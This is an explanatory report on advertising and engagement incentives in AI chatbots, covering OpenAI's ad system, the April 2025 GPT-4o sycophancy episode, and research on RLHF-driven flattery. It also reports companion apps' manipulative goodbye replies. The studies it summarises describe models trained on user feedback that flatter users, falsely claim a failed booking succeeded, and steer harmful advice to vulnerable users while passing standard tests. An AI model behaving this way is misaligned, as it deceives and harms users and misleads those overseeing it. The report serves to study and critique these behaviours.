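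*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people picked an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine placed those books more prominently, 22.4% of people chose one, slightly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, fewer than one person in ten detected the promotion.

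People might resist more when spending their own money than when getting a free e-book. The result partly supports OpenAI's design, since an ad in a box below the answer is more like a search placement than a persuasive chatbot. But the finding about labels suggests that a label would not protect users if sponsorship moved into the conversation.

Making a chatbot favour sponsors would take little technical effort. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues instructed existing models to favour sponsors and gave them requests from simulated customers. Most of the models put the company's interests ahead of the customer's in at least some situations. In 83% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

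OpenAI has begun testing conversational ads. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, announced in September 2026, which let a user who clicks on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business. ChatGPT's own answers can remain independent, but the user goes from getting advice to getting a sales pitch in the same chat format. The Next Web (2026) had warned in April that conversational ads could blur the line between commercial and other content more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried.

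The day after OpenAI's ad test began, Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, pointed to the company's statement that it would add "formats, objectives and buying models", which he thought left a very large loophole. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a new format, ads with pictures that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

### What the ads system knows about a person

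OpenAI's privacy principle limits what advertisers receive, but the company itself can use much more. During the test, it matched ads to the topic of the current conversation, to past chats and to the ads a person had clicked on or hidden. Advertisers received only totals, such as views and clicks. Battelle described this as leasing people's data in aggregate instead of selling it, while still targeting them personally.

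An advertiser may still learn about a user's conversation from a click. A shop could, for example, write a hint aimed at people furnishing a home alone for the first time in years, and give that ad its own web link. Anyone who arrives through the link probably had a conversation about something like that, although the shop never saw it. The inference is uncertain because OpenAI treats hints as guidance and may show the ad in other conversations. The company also says it has protections against very narrow targeting.

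Data also flows from advertisers to OpenAI. Advertisers can install OpenAI's tracking tools, which report purchases to OpenAI so that it can measure and improve campaigns. OpenAI also lets advertisers target "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means lists of people a business already knows. OpenAI's promise never to sell conversations doesn't limit what it can learn about its users from other companies.

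Users have some useful controls. They can see which ads they have been shown, ask why, delete the data and stop the system from using past chats. Free users can also refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day. This option makes the trade between ads and usage unusually clear, though it is hardest on people who depend on the free service.

The protections for children and for sensitive subjects rely on software that guesses someone's age or the nature of a conversation. A 16-year-old who gives a false age will see ads if the software takes them for an adult. Sensitive subjects are just as hard to separate from others. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI said in October that its checks kept ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. In the same announcement, OpenAI publicised results from advertisers including WeightWatchers and Dose, a wellness brand. These examples don't prove a violation,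 since an ad for a diet programme could appear below a recipe without breaking the rule, but they show how much the protection depends on which health-related conversations OpenAI treats as sensitive.

Researchers can study targeting from outside by holding scripted conversations and recording the ads that appear. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. Data reported in August in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) suggests that ad matching was still fairly crude then. Neither approach can reveal which of a person's old conversations contributed to a match; only OpenAI has that information.

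### Does a longer conversation earn more?

How much ads reward longer conversations depends on what advertisers pay for. Some of OpenAI's advertisers pay for each view, so every extra ad shown earns OpenAI money. But by August, OpenAI said that most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases. Under that kind of bidding, forty messages about the plot of a film earn nothing unless the user clicks on an ad, while three messages about a washing machine may earn several dollars.

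This gives OpenAI a stronger reason to attract shopping questions than to prolong conversations in general. eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reported that Colin Fleming, one of OpenAI's marketing chiefs, said 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent". The rule against ads near mental health has the useful side effect that, if the software applies it correctly, a lonely person's long late-night conversation brings in no advertising revenue while it lasts.

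Frequent use is still valuable, partly because a person's earlier chats can make later ads more relevant. OpenAI can also earn more from the same amount of use. In March, about 85% of users were eligible for ads but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, and a spokesperson told The Star that this left considerable room for growth. The company has since tried putting several advertisers in one ad unit, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*.

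The principle of long-term value addresses this danger, but it covers only time spent. OpenAI tracks return visits and has defended them as a sign of usefulness, so a product team could aim for more frequent visits without breaking the rule. The pledge also became less prominent after January. In the February announcement, the paragraph headed "Long-term value" discusses making ads relevant and doesn't mention time spent. The closing list of things that "will always remain true" covers independent answers, private conversations and users' control. The pledge still applies, because OpenAI referred readers back to the January principles. Outsiders have almost no way to check it, because they would need to know what the company measures in its tests and which results lead it to release a new version.

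### Hitzig's resignation and the case for free access

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the week the test began. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay on 11 February 2026, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* She objected to building an advertising business on what people had confided to ChatGPT. She wrote that users had created an "archive of human candor" about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, in part because they thought the chatbot had no hidden agenda, and that ads based on it could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. She didn't think advertising itself was immoral, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run.

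She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later ones, because a growing advertising business would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. She pointed out that Facebook had once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and that those promises had eroded. Events since February partly support her argument. OpenAI has added Sponsored Agents, custom audiences and more places for ads within ten months. But it has not withdrawn any of the five principles, and no one has shown that an advertiser changed an answer.

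Hitzig proposed three other approaches. Businesses that use AI to replace a lot of human labour could pay a surcharge to subsidise free access, much as American telephone companies contribute to a fund for rural and low-income households. A company that carries ads could give an independent body binding power over how it uses conversations. Control of users' data could instead go to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to them. Her example was MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health data.

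Of the three proposals, only the surcharge would remove the need for ads. OpenAI can more easily try it now that businesses supply most of its revenue, though customers could avoid the charge by moving to a competitor. The other two proposals would keep the ads but let someone outside the company see how it uses the data. None of OpenAI's own principles provides for that outside access.

OpenAI says ads pay for access by giving people who can't afford $20 a month a better model and fewer limits, and that they give small businesses a new way to find customers. This is a serious argument when around eleven in twelve users pay nothing. But so far ads cover only a small part of the cost of serving them. Ad revenue of $2 billion a year is less than $2 for each of the roughly 1.1 billion non-paying users, while thirty messages a week at a cent apiece would cost about $16 a year. On these rough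 numbers, OpenAI would need about eight times as much advertising revenue to pay for its free service, and it would be under pressure to show more ads or better-targeted ones until they covered the cost.

In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of people dismissing ads. In August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong. It gave no numbers either time. A low dismissal rate shows few people bothered to close an ad, which is weak evidence about trust. The March result also came after only six weeks, when most users saw no ads on a typical day.

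OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing a comparison of users with and without ads, covering how much they trust ChatGPT, how long they stay and what they buy. According to Newsroom America, it is working with measurement firms on similar experiments that compare regions to find out whether its ads cause extra purchases.

### What rival companies do

Anthropic ruled out advertising on 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI's test began. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers and that Claude would not promote products users hadn't asked about. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it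 changed this policy.

The pledge costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from companies and it has far fewer free users to support. Altman made a similar point in response, writing that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", though Claude also has a free version.

Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). This statement is much weaker than Anthropic's promise, and it applied only to the app. Google already showed ads alongside the AI-written answers in its search engine. Its search advertising pays for Gemini, so the company can wait to see whether users accept ads in ChatGPT.

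Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to select posts and ads on its other services, including Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation in this way, and it left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first. People elsewhere who use the assistant cannot opt out. A rule like answer independence would do little to limit this, because the assistant can give impartial answers while Meta earns money from the questions. Users are also less likely to notice the connection, because the ad may appear days later in a different app.

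## How can users' approval teach a model to flatter them?

Labs use people's reactions to train their models and to choose which versions to release, so a model can learn to please its users even when no advertiser is involved. The best-known result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when doing so misleads them or goes against their interests.

### From a thumbs-up to a habit

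OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the clearest public description of the process. The company begins post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to favour those that score highly. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI wrote that the choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's behaviour.

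A simplified score with two signals shows how much the weights matter:

reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

Here *w* is the weight on users' approval. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply explains the flaw and scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval. A flattering reply praises the plan, mentions the flaw in passing, and scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

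| Weight on approval (*w*) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The candid reply scores higher overall when *w* is below one third, and the flattering reply scores higher when *w* is above it. An engineer who raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 may only want the model to take more notice of its users, but the change unintentionally favours the flattering reply, even though the quality signal still rates the candid one higher.

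A small difference in reward can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's judgements of a model's answers. In an idealised version of this training, each reply's new probability is proportional to

old probability × *e*^(*β* × reward)

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the model gives the flattering reply 20% of the time before training, and *w* is 0.5, so that flattery has an advantage of 0.1. With *β* at 10, the model will flatter 40% of the time, and with *β* at 30, 83% of the time. If *w* is 0.2 instead, the same strong training cuts flattery to about 2%. Training harder is therefore no cure for a badly weighted reward. The formula also implies that training can only amplify what is already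 there, so a model that never flattered would not start.

Real training only approximates this formula. But Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for a simpler method, in which a company generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A trait common among the top-scoring answers becomes even more common.

Users' approval can also favor flattery when a company chooses between whole models. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use. If it then launches the version people liked most, approval has influenced the model in both training and selection. The A/B test is also a poor safeguard against flattery in that case, because the users who enjoy being flattered also judge the result.

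### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In the example, this corresponds to *w* rising above one third, though OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

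OpenAI's checks before the launch gave mixed results. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it "felt" slightly off. Several were more worried about changes in its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not asked them to look for. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

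OpenAI had an update with good metrics, but a few testers had doubts about it. The company chose to release it on 24 and 25 April. Users soon posted examples of its flattery, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes several. ChatGPT praised a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick. When a user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

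By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

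### What OpenAI confirmed and what critics inferred

OpenAI confirmed that it trained the model on users' ratings, launched it because users in the test responded well, and measured usage patterns, among other things, in A/B tests. It did not say in either of its accounts that it rewarded the model for longer conversations or return visits, or that it wanted the model to flatter people. The New York Times investigation reported that this version won its test on return visits. That fits OpenAI's mention of usage patterns, but neither of OpenAI's accounts confirms it.

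Georgetown Law attributed the episode partly to commercial incentives, since companies want people to enjoy their products and an agreeable chatbot is one way to achieve that. It also listed cuts to safety work in the preceding year. OpenAI had dissolved a team working on the control of very advanced AI, nearly half of its AGI safety researchers had reportedly left, and the Financial Times had reported large cuts to the time and resources for safety testing. This record makes it more plausible that OpenAI was in a hurry. But the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so more time on them would probably not have caught the flattery.

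Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on post-training, considered the change an error in training and evaluation. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he reported that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought it was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the reaction. But people who train models' behaviour at the leading labs had told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This testimony is useful, but it comes from private conversations with people who have an interest in the answer, and others may decide which measurements matter at launch.

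It is unclear what was new in the April update. The programmer Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. But OpenAI's first account described training on such ratings as the company's general practice. Perhaps the update made ratings count more directly. Lambert suspected that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and that high scores from this model were too easy for ChatGPT to get.

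For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users thought ChatGPT ended its answers with offers of more help to keep them engaged. But users' memories are not a reliable guide to how ChatGPT was trained. One user recalled the April version as objective and said the flattery began after May, which is roughly the reverse of what OpenAI reported.

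There is stronger evidence that the flattery was an error than that it was planned, but the error was connected to the business. A company that treats return visits as a key measure of success has less reason to be suspicious when users like a new model. Managers had also chosen both the measurements and the rule for acting on them.

### What happens when researchers reward attention directly

Some companies have openly tried to make chatbots more engaging. An early example is Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to invented characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a small scoring model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply. The app's records already showed where conversations had stopped, so they didn't need to pay anyone to rate replies. Without changing the chatbot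 itself, they had it write four candidate replies to each message and showed the user only the one with the highest score.

In a 30-day A/B test with new users, the researchers compared three versions of the scoring model with a chatbot that had none:

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
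| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that rewarded longer conversations increased length the most but retention the least. People were more likely to come back when the chatbot avoided replies they would have rejected. This supports the view that time spent and return visits measure different things, though the paper doesn't show which is closer to what users wanted on reflection. The researchers did not measure honesty or wellbeing, and the published text still has blanks in place of some results. The chatbot was also far weaker than current models. Still, the experiment shows that a company can raise retention on a live product by about 30% using only its own usage records.

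Chai's scoring model learned what worked on average, but a more capable chatbot could adapt to each person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

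The experiments used four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users disliked hearing about the error. The other two involved advice about a risky action and questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking assistant learned to claim that it had booked the ticket when the booking had failed.

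Williams and colleagues accepted that most people in a therapy conversation would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so they reran that setting with only 2% of users who would. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most approval, because treating everyone the same way would lose the approval of one group or the other. In the main experiment, the background information described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without that description.

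The researchers then tried to prevent the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant switched to another kind of manipulation. It stopped lying about the ticket and began to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

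The main weakness of this work is that no real users took part. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users easy to manipulate, and they call the setting with risky actions unrealistic. However, they also found a large increase in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to one model. It is still unknown how many real users reward harmful replies, and how clearly they reveal this in what they write.

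To study competition for an audience, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality, chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained the models to predict what the audience had thought of each message. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

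On social media, Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of contests against those of the untrained model, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts won 52.4% of contests, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou measured five kinds of harm for each of the two models, and harm increased in nine of the ten cases.

Some of the increases are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% also raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment suggests that competition often but not always rewards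 dishonesty, depending on the model and on what its audience likes.

### How much of the problem comes from ratings?

If people reliably preferred correct answers, training on their preferences would reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues tested several publicly available reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. They added a hint from the user that pointed to a wrong answer to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Selecting high-scoring replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

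Sycophancy may depend on who rates the replies. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought it probably results when the same person writes the question and judges the answer, and Shapira and colleagues make the same conjecture. A person who believes something false will tend to prefer a reply that repeats it, while an independent rater may not share the belief. Thumbs-up buttons always collect ratings from the person who asked the question.

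*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found a weaker bias toward agreement in three large collections of human judgements, the kind of data that labs use to train reward models. In a collection from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points, with ties in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in a collection called Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

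The exceptions are more worrying. When users made invalid moral claims or misjudged a dispute with someone else, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This difference fits Schulman's suggestion, because Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. But the two collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

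Labs now often use a language model instead of a person to judge answers, and this can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that could lead an automated judge to reward agreement. They trained a small model with judges that emphasised these values and compared it with versions trained with judges that gave them less weight. After 1,000 training steps, the emphasis had raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce it, but it arose without any user ratings.

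*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the usual explanation. It measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. The first test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The second measured agreement with users' opinions, with 50% being neutral, and the third measured excessive validation and similar behaviour in personal advice.

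The table gives each model's sycophancy score, in per cent, after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferences, and in the final version.

| Model | Giving up correct answers | Agreeing with opinions | Flattering advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

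Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on opinions in OLMo 3, came when its developers rewarded it for answers that a computer could check rather than for user approval.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied agreement with the user, then measured how strongly different examples produced it. The four highest-scoring datasets were always for supervised fine-tuning, which used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. They conclude that developers' choice of data deserves more of the blame for sycophancy, and users' preferences less.

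This doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode. The three models learned from prepared collections of preferences, while OpenAI had added ratings from a live product and given them enough weight to upset an existing balance. Larger models may also behave differently. And much of the data for supervised fine-tuning came from leading labs' models, so some of the flattery may have come from the preference training those models had already had. Both explanations can be true, since a model can learn an agreeable manner from the examples it imitates, and a badly weighted reward can then make the model much more flattering.

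### Launch tests and the Model Spec

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on testers' judgement even when A/B tests looked good, and that it was adding sycophancy tests to its review. It also planned to let some volunteers try new models early and to publish known limitations with each update. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, to its standard safety tests.

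Lowering *w* in the reward makes approval count for less, but enough approval can still outweigh a loss of quality. If a model has to pass a sycophancy test before release, however, its popularity can't make up for failing. How much this protects users depends on where the company sets the pass mark and whether it makes exceptions under pressure. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had neither disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on releases nor arranged independent checks of its fixes. Outsiders could judge whether the rule works if companies published their pass marks and the cases in which a popular model had failed.

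A lab can also correct the reward itself by penalizing replies that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with *w* at 0.5, the penalty would be 0.1, equal to the flattering reply's advantage. The lab would need software that reliably detects such agreement, which is hard to detect when a reply only implies it. A model under strong pressure may learn to agree in ways the software misses, much as the booking assistant found a subtler way to avoid mentioning its error.

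OpenAI also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language models should be optimised for people's wellbeing, supports this change. It warns that short-term ratings teach models to confuse emotional support with endorsing a person's beliefs. But a lab can find out within seconds whether someone liked an answer, while the effect of advice to leave a job may take a year to appear.

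OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Its October 2025 version lists three aims: to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational damage that could threaten its ability to operate. It does not list engagement as an aim. The guidance on sycophancy that Georgetown Law quoted in July 2025 said that the assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It also said that the assistant's factual answers should not change with the user's stated opinion, and that it should give constructive criticism when someone asks for a view of their work.

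The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update. The rule failed because no launch test enforced it and a reward signal encouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Several of these are relevant to flattery. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also explained how a model should use conversations and memories as evidence of what someone wants, and removed much of the detailed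 guidance on style.

The new version is based on faithfulness to intent, which leaves a hard question about people who want to be flattered. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often looked for affirming answers and valued them. Correcting such a person at every turn would be unkind and probably not very useful. A model could acknowledge someone's distress without confirming a false belief, but it would have to tell which parts of a message call for comfort and which for correction.

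The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new document and said it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

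### What sycophancy scores leave out

The final scores of the three small models range from about 43% to 94%, depending mostly on the test. SmolLM3 gave up correct answers less often than the other two, yet it agreed with users' opinions about 92% of the time. A single sycophancy score would not show this difference. The results also do not transfer to ChatGPT or Claude, which are much larger and were trained differently.

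Many tests also count all agreement as sycophancy. If a user correctly says that a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy, the model should agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore wrote 3,298 test messages and recorded whether the claims in them deserved support. Their automated grader counts agreement as a failure only when the model should have corrected or questioned the user, and it matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when the researchers put a profile of the user just before the question, so a lab that tests its model without one will underestimate how often the finished product flatters people.

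Other kinds of manipulation need different tests. DarkBench, a benchmark from 2025, has 660 prompts that check for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including sycophancy and attempts to keep people talking by posing as a friend. Labs have since replaced the models it originally tested, so those scores are a poor guide to current products. Short test conversations also can't show whether a chatbot becomes more agreeable over weeks of use.

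Harmful behaviour that a model shows only to certain users is the hardest to detect. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language as they had before the training. When only 2% of users had rewarded harmful replies, there was no difference in scores. Mixing safety examples into the training improved some scores, but the therapy chatbot still gave vulnerable users harmful encouragement. The tests missed the problem because their questions didn't resemble the conversations that triggered it.

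Williams and colleagues suggest checking the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it saw in training, especially those that an automated judge has flagged. When a product learns from live ratings, only the company has those conversations. It could group them by signs that the user is vulnerable and compare the advice each group received, instead of relying on an average across all users, 98% of whom have no cause for complaint.

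## What do memory, companionship and unprompted messages add?

Features around the model, such as a store of past conversations, a named character or unprompted messages, can make a chatbot hard to give up even if it never flatters anyone. Economists call whatever a customer loses by changing supplier a switching cost. For most software this is a few hours of setup, but for a chatbot it can include a record of the customer's life and, for some people, something that feels like a relationship.

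### How the features help, and how they make leaving harder

Memory saves people from repeating themselves. Someone with a complicated illness can describe it once and get answers that take it into account for months. A competitor's chatbot starts with no record, so it may give this person worse answers at first even if its model is better. Memory can also look like affection. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed young adults who had dated AI companions. One woman said that when her companion brought up a small detail from days earlier, she felt he had genuinely remembered it.

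A persona with the same name and manner every day lets people know what to expect, which helps if they are practising a language or writing a long story with it. But users can get that character only from its maker, which can change or withdraw it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes how some users mourned GPT-4o after OpenAI removed it from its main interface at the launch of GPT-5. It also describes Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it.

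Voice helps people who find typing difficult. Knox and colleagues cite work on simple voice assistants as aids for autistic adolescents and for people with multiple sclerosis or limited mobility. Voice and animation also make a character seem more alive. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but went back because its characters moved their hands and mouths as they talked. His account doesn't show how much of the appeal came from the voice and how much from the animation.

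A closing question is useful when the chatbot needs more information, such as how many people a recipe should feed. When the conversation is already finished, the user has to ignore the question to leave. For example, when a man told his companion on xAI's Grok that her words had made him feel better, the chatbot replied with a request to say more about how he was feeling now.

Notifications can remind someone to take a pill, but they also weaken the argument that return visits show real value. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse can prolong a visit but can't start one. A notification, however, can prompt someone to visit on impulse. A Character.AI user who was visiting her boyfriend got a notification asking why she was "with a person and not me right now".

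Agents, which carry out tasks for a user, go further than unprompted messages when they act without being asked. An agent might renew a user's car insurance before it lapses, and the user may then no longer know who the insurer is or when the policy ends.

When users try to leave, some companies appeal to their emotions as well as warning them of practical losses. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose their chats and characters, and also "the love that we shared". The warning about lost data is fair, since deletion may be permanent, but the mention of love adds no information about the data.

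### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the company a last chance to keep them in the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how common this is by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest ones.

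They then audited six popular companion apps. The abstract calls the material "real farewells", but the researchers sent them. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and they recorded the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. Two coders read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

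- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that leaving hurts the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, or implying that the user needs permission to go

The coders found at least one tactic in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

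The apps' business models don't neatly explain the pattern. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five. The researchers also picked popular characters at random for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, which may have affected those apps' rates. According to Knox and colleagues, Character.AI has a character called "possessive boyfriend", and someone who chooses it may want a jealous reply. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from training for engagement, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics.

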